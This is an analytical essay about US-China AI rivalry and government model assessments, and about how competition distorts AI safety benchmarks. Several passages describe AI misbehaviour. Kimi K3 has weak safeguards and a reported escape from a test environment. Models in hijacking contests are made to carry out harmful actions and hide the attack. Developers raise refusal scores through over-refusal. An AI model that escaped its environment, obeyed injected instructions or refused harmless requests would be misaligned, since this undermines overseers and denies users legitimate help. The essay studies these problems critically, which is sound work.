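NIST published its findings on DeepSeek in a September 2025 release that also quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that this showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The findings support part of this claim, since the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. But CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models, so it had no evidence about French or South Korean ones. The word "dominates" also fits GPT-5 much better than Claude Opus 4, which did worse than DeepSeek in mathematics.

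The slogans about Kimi K3 appeared on social media, separately from the government assessment. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), Lutnick cited the preliminary assessment, limited to hacking, that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July 2026, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, backed him. Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi should stop, that American models were still ahead, and that the gap was even wider if one counted models inside the labs.

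The assessment supports him on hacking, but the institutes did not measure science, ordinary office work, cost or unreleased models. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which is worrying whichever country is ahead.

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, also used the assessment to rebut Moonshot. In the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), he said the company claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable. Moonshot's claim was more modest, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The company said the model performed at the frontier but still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

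CAISI's wording became more careful between 2025 and 2026. CAISI put "Shortcomings and Risks" in the title of its DeepSeek release. In December 2025, it described Kimi K2 Thinking without a quotation from the secretary and acknowledged "growing depth" in China's AI sector. In May 2026 it listed DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower cost among its key findings, and in July it used "probably" for its main conclusions about GLM-5.2. Format explains part of the difference, because the DeepSeek text was a press release and the GLM-5.2 text was a technical report. But CAISI (2026) also kept the hedges in its short web summary of the GLM-5.2 results.

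Other organisations drop the hedges when they repeat the results. *Red Lines* (2026), published in June by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI had measured this in 2025 for an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528. DeepSeek had since released V4 Pro, and CAISI's May evaluation of that model did not include a hijacking test, so the present tense was unjustified. The Washington Times (2026) printed the sentence six days later, still without the model's name.

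In November, two House committees wrote that NIST had identified a model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) as the most cyber-capable open-weight model "released to date". They may have meant the GLM-5.2 assessment by NIST's CAISI, but CAISI had said only that the model was "probably" the most capable when it was released in June. Within a week of that assessment's publication, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was better.

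### Rival estimates of the gap

People arguing about an AI race can choose from many estimates. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opened issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, with UK AISI's finding that the gap in hacking ability was shrinking (Clark, 2026). NDTV reported the institute's finding that two Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited a seven-month average from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

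In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at 3%, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, and quoted Stanford University's annual AI Index. Seven weeks later, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Tom's Hardware used Artificial Analysis scores to argue that China was slipping back.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
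|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Best Chinese and American models in five subjects, partly on private tests | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models and earlier closed ones, on hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, separate estimate | Open-weight and closed models from any country | About 4 months |
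| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Best Chinese and American models on a combined index | 47 against 65 points, or 28% |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, reported October 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | About 3% |

Different figures for the gap between two models can all be correct. CAISI found that V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a gap of only 3%. On the PortBench software test, they scored 44% and 78%, so V4 Pro's score was 44% lower. Percentage gaps look small on an easy test because both models score close to the maximum. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem, but the result depends on how fast American models were improving during those months.

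Percentage gaps are even less informative when the scores are ratings like those in chess, because the zero point on such a scale is arbitrary. For its 2025 edition, Stanford compared the two countries on LMArena, which rates models by users' votes. If one model were rated 1,500 and another 1,460, the gap would be 2.7%, and voters would prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800, a gap of 37%. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut that gap to 20% without changing either model's chance of solving any task.

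The date of an estimate also matters, because the gap narrows when a Chinese company releases a model and widens after the next American release. According to China Daily, Bloomberg's estimate fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford's figure for March was 2.7%. If both had measured the same thing, the gap would have more than tripled between March and May and then shrunk back. China Daily quoted both as signs of the same trend.

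Estimates of the trend also differ. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between the two countries widening, with the Artificial Analysis index, which shows it staying roughly constant. UK AISI found a shrinking gap, but only for hacking and only for open-weight models, so its finding contradicts neither.

The choice of American models can reverse the ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that A Security, an Israeli company, had models look for planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five American models, and GLM-5.3 matched or beat all five. The company built the applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. But it did not test any of Anthropic's models, and it ran every model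 inside its own four-agent system. The result is useful to a customer choosing a model for that system, but it is weak evidence of which country is ahead.

### Arguments for speed

Sacks gave the clearest example of using opposite readings of the gap to argue for light regulation. On 17 July, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reported Sacks's first reaction to Kimi K3, which had just topped a coding leaderboard. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, blaming state regulations, bans on data centres and plans for federal agencies to approve models in advance. Six days later, he read the new assessment as proof that America was well ahead and that Trump's light regulation was working.

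These positions are consistent if light regulation creates the lead, because he can then cite either a small or a large lead as a reason to keep regulation light. But then no test result could change his mind about regulation, so the results are not what persuaded him. He had made a similar argument from a mid-sized estimate of the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026) quotes him as saying that America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

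Other people connected Kimi K3 to their own causes. Constantin reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and that Gary Marcus questioned the $1 trillion that American companies were spending on AI. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought Chinese advances could be a "gift" to American companies because they strengthen the case against regulation.

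Supporters of export controls on advanced chips have also cited both a small American lead over China, as evidence that the controls are being evaded, and a large one, as evidence that they work. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the lead at about three months, not the commonly cited 18, and accused DeepSeek of evading the controls, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In another report, the committee attributed China's "lagging model capabilities" to its weak chips and urged firmer enforcement.

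Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has discussed the AI race and safety results together since early 2025. Days after DeepSeek's R1 unsettled the markets, he wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that export controls had become more important. In a podcast a week later, he said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's test of whether models give out rare information about biological weapons, though he did not think the model was dangerous yet.

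Anthropic published no figures for that test, although CAISI later found DeepSeek's safeguards weak using different methods. Weak safeguards alone are not a reason to restrict chips, since a company with few chips can be just as careless. They become a reason if the models will soon be dangerous and anyone can download them, because limiting computing power would then limit the harm. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so chip controls would also help its business.

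By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, but only by as much as America's lead allowed. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none had a clear answer. Without a stated number, people can always cite a larger lead as a reason to extend it further.

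The career advice organization 80,000 Hours used similar evidence to argue the opposite, that the fear of China overtaking is a weaker objection to slowing down than many people think. It estimated that China was about six and a half months behind and argued that China could not keep up without American chips.

### Proposals that use the tests

In *Red Lines*, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, arguing that existing assessments came too late. CAISI published its report on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release and its report on GLM-5.2 after 31 days. It had finished the GLM-5.2 report nine days before publishing it.

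The case of Kimi K3 shows why faster government assessments would help. For a week before the government's assessment appeared, officials and reporters relied on a leaderboard and on Moonshot's own claims. The day before it appeared, Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Alibaba, which makes competing models, owns the newspaper, as the article discloses.

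Faster testing would also be narrower. Even after a week, UK AISI and CAISI had run only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3. A three-day assessment would cover less, and readers might still treat it as an assessment of the whole model. A quick, clearly labelled safeguard test followed by a full report would reduce that risk.

CNAS also objected to comparing countries at all. It argued that rankings breed complacency when America's lead grows and "defeatism" when it shrinks, and that policymakers should instead ask what harm a Chinese model can do. That question is more useful for many decisions, because an American model's ability to write a better exploit does not protect a hospital from one written by a Chinese model. UK AISI similarly warned against complacency over the gap it had estimated.

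The House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee claimed in November that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind, especially in hacking. They relied on an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. On that evidence, the gap had narrowed by only about a month, and the developer may compete with Zhipu. The Chinese model's reported ability to build exploits is more worrying than the change in the gap, because anyone can download the model. The committees recommended building American alternatives, tracking where Chinese models are in use, sharing threat information and penalising companies that copy American models.

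Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the select committee, used the Kimi K3 assessment for a different purpose. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he asked four things:

- why the White House had removed two heads of CAISI, why the centre had taken down documentation about its agreements with companies, and why it had been blocked from publishing assessments, as the press had reported
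- how the department would respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards and its reported escape from a test environment
- how it would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director
- whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship

Khanna cited a gap of three to six months to argue for more testing, not faster development. He quoted the Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship. CAISI's three 2026 reports include no such evaluations. Under the plan, CAISI is to publish "as appropriate", so the omission may not breach it. CAISI may also have run the tests and kept the results private. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September.

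### Distillation allegations

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often do it with their own models, but American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing it secretly with American ones. After Kimi K3's release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

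The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that the hacking results support Kratsios. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, although it did very well on general coding rankings. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would learn general coding but little about exploits.

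The same pattern would appear if Moonshot had trained less on hacking. The pattern may not even need explaining, because Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reported after a week of use that the model was "meh" overall and that some experts doubted the distillation claim. Colville raises a further difficulty in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, reporting that a later Moonshot model came within a few points of Mythos 5 on a hacking benchmark even though the company had removed dangerous cyber data from its training, so a model can evidently become good at hacking without many examples of it.

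Records of accounts and traffic would be much better evidence than a pattern of scores. The House committees wrote that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers. The committees concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on this. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese companies deny it. The allegation, if true, would explain how a model got its abilities but wouldn't make the model less capable.

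### Chinese responses

Chinese officials have mostly responded to the politics rather than the test scores. When governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, the foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. At China's main AI conference in July 2026, as American accusations over Kimi K3 grew, President Xi Jinping presented his country as a benefactor of open-source AI.

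Chinese media use American reports as evidence of both American hostility and Chinese success. In September, the news site Huxiu (2026) carried a translation of *Red Lines*. In a preface, the translators wrote that the supposed threats served to lobby the American government to suppress China, and that the text did not represent objective fact. But the headline presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground on two fronts.

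The China Daily article was more balanced than its headline. It quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, but also Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, who said Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use.

Chinese organisations also test American models, with less attention to which country is ahead. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published the results of risk tests on Chinese and American models together and reported that none had crossed its "red lines". Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, has since launched a platform that runs risk tests on models from several countries.

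In August, Z.ai announced that its own tests showed GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Because of this, it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The announcement may have been both precaution and promotion, as with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

### Whether race talk changes what countries do

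Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if no race existed, because it makes countries feel insecure and discourages cooperation. If a real race followed, developers might neglect safety to win it. Their argument was conceptual and included no data on how officials responded to such talk. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the idea that China was racing America to superhuman AI a dangerous fiction.

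An earlier mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman shows how the size of a lead could matter. Two teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much to spend on safety, from 0 to 1. That number is also the chance that its system is safe if it wins. Spending more on safety slows a team down by the same amount. If both teams know how far ahead the leader is, the most the leader can spend on safety without tempting its rival to cut corners and overtake is

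safety = lead ÷ hostility

Hostility is 0 if a team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and 1 if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and a hostility of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If hostility falls to 0.5, that limit rises to 0.6. The rival could then overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of winning safely. If it stays behind, there is a 60% chance that the leader wins safely, which the rival values half as much as winning safely itself, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

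In the model's terms, Amodei's policy increases the lead, while Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worry that talk of a race increases hostility. Both changes affect safety, so a country that widened its lead through very hostile measures might gain little safety. The danger in the model also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities. This could be an argument against publishing lag estimates, but real companies can already study each other's released models.

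Historical cases suggest that better measurement doesn't always end a race. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl made this point in 2022 about the "missile gap", the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviets had very few, but the United States went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

Qian thinks something similar is happening with AI. Benchmarks have consistently put China behind, she writes, but people in Washington point to its engineers, electricity and data. She argues that these advantages are misunderstood. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 still did in 2025. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that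 matches people at most tasks. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, are trying to build it, so the two countries' firms may be racing even if their governments have different goals.

Binding American policy is difficult to trace to CAISI's tests of Chinese models. Chip controls date from October 2022, and parts of the Commerce Department barred DeepSeek from staff devices in March 2025, six months before CAISI's first report. The Action Plan then ordered the tests. CAISI's results have mostly given committees and think tanks evidence for positions they already held. A test result seems to have had more influence when it came from an American company, since Anthropic's announcement about Mythos helped turn the administration towards testing models before release.

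### Shared tests and cooperation

The same evaluations can also help governments cooperate. UK AISI and CAISI worked together on the Kimi K3 assessment, and AISI reports that an international network of government testers met in Seoul that July to work on common methods. But both efforts mainly involve allies. China was not a founding member of the network, and American officials almost immediately used the joint assessment in arguments about winning the AI race.

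Cooperation between the rivals is a harder case. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments have not agreed on a name for the dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

A shared test would give the two governments something concrete to discuss. Neither benefits if criminals can download a model that takes over company networks, and Z.ai's delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes the danger seriously. They could agree on a simulated attack and on what a developer should do before releasing a model that completes it, without comparing their best models. Each would still have to trust the other's testers or let outsiders run the test, and a government that believes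 it is in a race may refuse to reveal how well its models did.

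## What competition over scores does to the tests

Once a score helps a company win customers, the company has a reason to raise that score whether or not its model becomes safer. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote in the context of monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in a later, simpler wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

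Suppose a safeguard test contains 400 known jailbreaks. At first no developer trains on them, and a model that blocks 90% of them also blocks about 90% of the jailbreaks that real attackers write. A rival then trains its model on the 400 prompts. That model blocks 99% of them but only 70% of new ones, so it ranks first even though it is easier to break. Developers can also raise their published scores by dropping tests on which they do badly or by promoting tests on which bigger models score higher.

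### Safety scores that rise with general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, measured how many safety benchmarks improve as AI models' general ability improves. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that differs most between models. This sum captured 71% of the variation between the models, so they treated it as each model's capability score.

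Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative value means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The researchers called correlations below 0.4 low.

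| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
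| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work, and accurately report progress on ethics and truthfulness, though not on jailbreak resistance.

The formula used to score a test can matter as much as what the test measures. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy, while a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20.

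The "around half" figure depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a science exam, because researchers had used it in experiments on supervising advanced AI, but few customers would mistake it for a safety score. Their models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to produce higher correlations than comparing similar models would. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is also better for its users, even if the improvement came from size alone.

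Ren and colleagues named public relations as one cause of safetywashing, though they didn't measure companies' motives. Their best example is Google DeepMind, which reported results on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety metric. BBQ's creators had included those questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, and scores on them had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, has since confirmed part of this. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that ethics benchmarks largely follow capability. It also found that BBQ's accuracy score agrees more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Companies'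 release documents often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

Desai and colleagues found that models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which measure whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A developer can therefore move up a refusal ranking by making its model refuse more readily, and the refusal score won't show the added refusals of harmless requests.

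Tests of agents have similar weaknesses. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. R-Judge uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

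About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models.

Wang and colleagues found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, possibly because it was too weak to finish the tasks. On R-Judge, it wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless records, the worst result of the 18 models. The researchers ran each model only once per benchmark, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A company can therefore advertise whichever ranking favors its model.

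### Many private attempts at one leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, measures which answers people like, but companies use its rankings as a general sign of quality. xAI's launch post for Grok 4.1 advertised the model's first place there but did not mention that the model had become more sycophantic.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena contests between models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Companies could enter unreleased versions of a model under other names and publish only the score of the version they released. The researchers counted 27 such private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The abstract of the paper's conference version repeats the figure of 27 but attributes it only to "one provider".

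Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they didn't show that Meta published its best one. Instead, they tried the method themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Then they entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. With a 38-point lead, the higher-scoring version would win about 55% of votes against the other.

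Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, which is true. It also said that any provider could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It estimated that testing 50 versions raised a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It objected that the paper's simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. The simulation does look like an unreliable guide to how large the gains are, since the paper gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

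The disagreement is mostly about why one version scores higher than the others. If the versions are equally good, the winner was lucky, and Arena is right that more votes will correct its score. If they differ, the gain will last, but the company has picked the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most accurate or the safest. Willison thought that Arena, in its reply, ignored the incentive this gives companies to game the ranking.

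In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 with an Arena score from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain by training on Arena data, of which Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth. As they raised the share of this data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern of a large gain on the target and little elsewhere. Arena pointed out that a model, not people, judged ArenaHard, so the size of the gain on the real leaderboard is uncertain.

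Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had complained about its own treatment on the leaderboard. Arena still accepted some of their suggestions. It promised that if a company tested more than 10 versions of a model at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also promised, in a policy updated that September, to keep a public log of changes to its method (LMArena, 2025).

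### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified is a capability benchmark, but the way it failed matters for safety tests too. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and hidden tests check whether a model's fix works. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed every problem, and most developers came to report their scores on it when they launched models.

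In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that weren't requested. These flaws affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

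OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken. Since only about 70% were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass.

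Anthropic's models had outscored OpenAI's on both benchmarks by the time OpenAI abandoned them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for faults. The faults still seem real. OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

Safety tests can suffer from the same faults, with different consequences. A model that has seen the answers to a hacking test will look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary caution, while one that has seen the prompts in a jailbreak test will look safer than it is. Many collections of jailbreak prompts are public, including HarmBench, which Cisco used to test DeepSeek R1, so the prompts can end up in training data without anyone cheating. OpenAI acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

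### The race to the top

Dario Amodei has long argued that competition can also make AI safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a safer practice and publicises it. Customers, employees and reporters then ask its rivals why they don't do the same, and the rivals copy it to remove the advantage. The whole industry is then safer, and the first company has a reason to find something else to do better.

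Anthropic published a safety policy with capability thresholds in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Rivalry may not have been the main reason for these policies, because governments were asking for them at the time, including at the British AI summit in November 2023.

Public scores could work the same way, but more strongly, because buyers can compare two numbers more easily than two policies. The company with the worst published score has a reason to improve, and a company that publishes nothing has to explain why. Companies that expect to do well also have a reason to pay for harder tests, since an easy test gives everyone a similar score.

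Crash testing shows that this can happen. When Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, published its first results in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo's S40 earned them within months.

American crash tests also led manufacturers to concentrate on what was tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did as well. Passengers had gained much less than drivers from the original test, and the institute then added one for the passenger's side.

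### Whether agents have become harder to hijack

Resistance to agent hijacking is the best candidate for a safety measure that competition has improved. Companies advertise it, and it doesn't seem to come automatically with general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between resistance and general ability, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, cites early signs that more capable agents can be more vulnerable to attack.

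The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with Gray Swan in late 2025 was unusually demanding. The organisers offered $40,000 in prizes and gave 464 people 41 scenarios, such as an agent reading email or reviewing code. Attackers controlled one piece of the outside text and knew what harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack in its final answer. The organisers hid the models' names so that people wouldn't target a particular company.

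All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These low rates count every attempt, including ones that participants never submitted for judging. Across all models, 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, and a company could advertise either percentage.

The organisers have repeated the competition several times, and companies have joined in, as one would expect from the race-to-the-top argument. Google was not among the companies that Dziemian and colleagues named as collaborators, and its model did worst. By November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the newer developer Reflection, listed Google DeepMind as a partner. Reflection and rival companies were also co-sponsoring a large public bug bounty on hijacking. This is good evidence that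 competition leads companies to fund better tests.

It is harder to show that models across the industry have improved. Attackers succeeded less often against Anthropic's Opus 5 than against its predecessor on the same Gray Swan test. Other tests confirm that Anthropic is ahead, but they say little about its rivals' progress:

| Test | Attack success against Claude | Attack success against other models |
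|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE* (2026) | Haiku 4.5: 8.4% | GPT-4o mini: 33.8%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview: 41.9% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) | Sonnet 5: 10.7% | GPT-4o: 55.8%; three small open-weight models: 83.8% to 89.7% |

In the first test, Google's model was more than a year newer than GPT-4o mini and did worse. Both are small, cheap models, so their results may not apply to the companies' best ones. The second test compares a 2026 Claude model with much older or smaller ones, so it can't separate the effects of company, date and size.

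The independent evidence is stronger for jailbreaks, since UK AISI's testers took far longer to break one model than another released six months earlier. But the progress was mostly in preventing biological misuse, where companies' own safety policies had begun to require stronger safeguards, and those commitments may have contributed more to it than competition did.

Organisers of repeated hijacking contests could compare scores across rounds by keeping one old model in every round. Each round needs new scenarios because developers can train against old ones, but changing the scenarios makes scores from different rounds impossible to compare directly. Suppose attackers hijack the old model 4% of the time in the first round and 8% in the second, so the second round's attacks are about twice as effective against that model. If better attacks raise every model's rate in proportion, a new model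 that scores 3% in the second round would have scored about 1.5% in the first.

### When competition improves more than the score

A developer that wants a better hijacking score can block the attacks it knows about or make its model resist hijacking in general. The following invented figures start from a model that attackers hijack 10% of the time:

| What the developer does | Cost | Success of published attacks | Success of new attacks |
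|---|---|---|---|
| Filters out known attacks | $100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| Retrains the model to resist hijacking | $5 million | 3% | 3% |

If the ranking uses published attacks, a company that uses a cheap filter beats one that spends 50 times as much to retrain its model, but the retrained model wins easily if the attacks are new. Competition therefore tends to improve safety when making a model safer costs less than faking a high score, or when faking is impossible because nobody knows the questions in advance.

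Buying advance knowledge of a test can give a company an advantage over its competitors. Gray Swan gives the companies in its competition complete data on the attacks against their own models. That helps them repair real weaknesses, but it could also put them ahead of other developers if a later test reuses similar attacks. Companies that received more Chatbot Arena data had the same kind of advantage.

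A safety score also has to appear beside a measure of usefulness, or developers can raise it by making the model do less. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most attacks, but its success at the user's task still fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an attack was present. Of the 40 agent benchmarks in the *Taxonomy* review, 24 measure only safety, and an agent that did nothing would score very well on many of them.

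Competition improves safety most when the customer suffers the harm. A company whose agent leaks its passwords will pay for a model that resists hijacking, so a developer can earn back the cost of retraining. If a stranger jailbreaks the same model to get help with a weapon, the customer loses nothing and may even prefer a model that refuses less. The developer's reason to spend more on preventing such misuse then has to come from regulators, investors or its own conscience.

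## Which laws and testing practices restrain promotional claims

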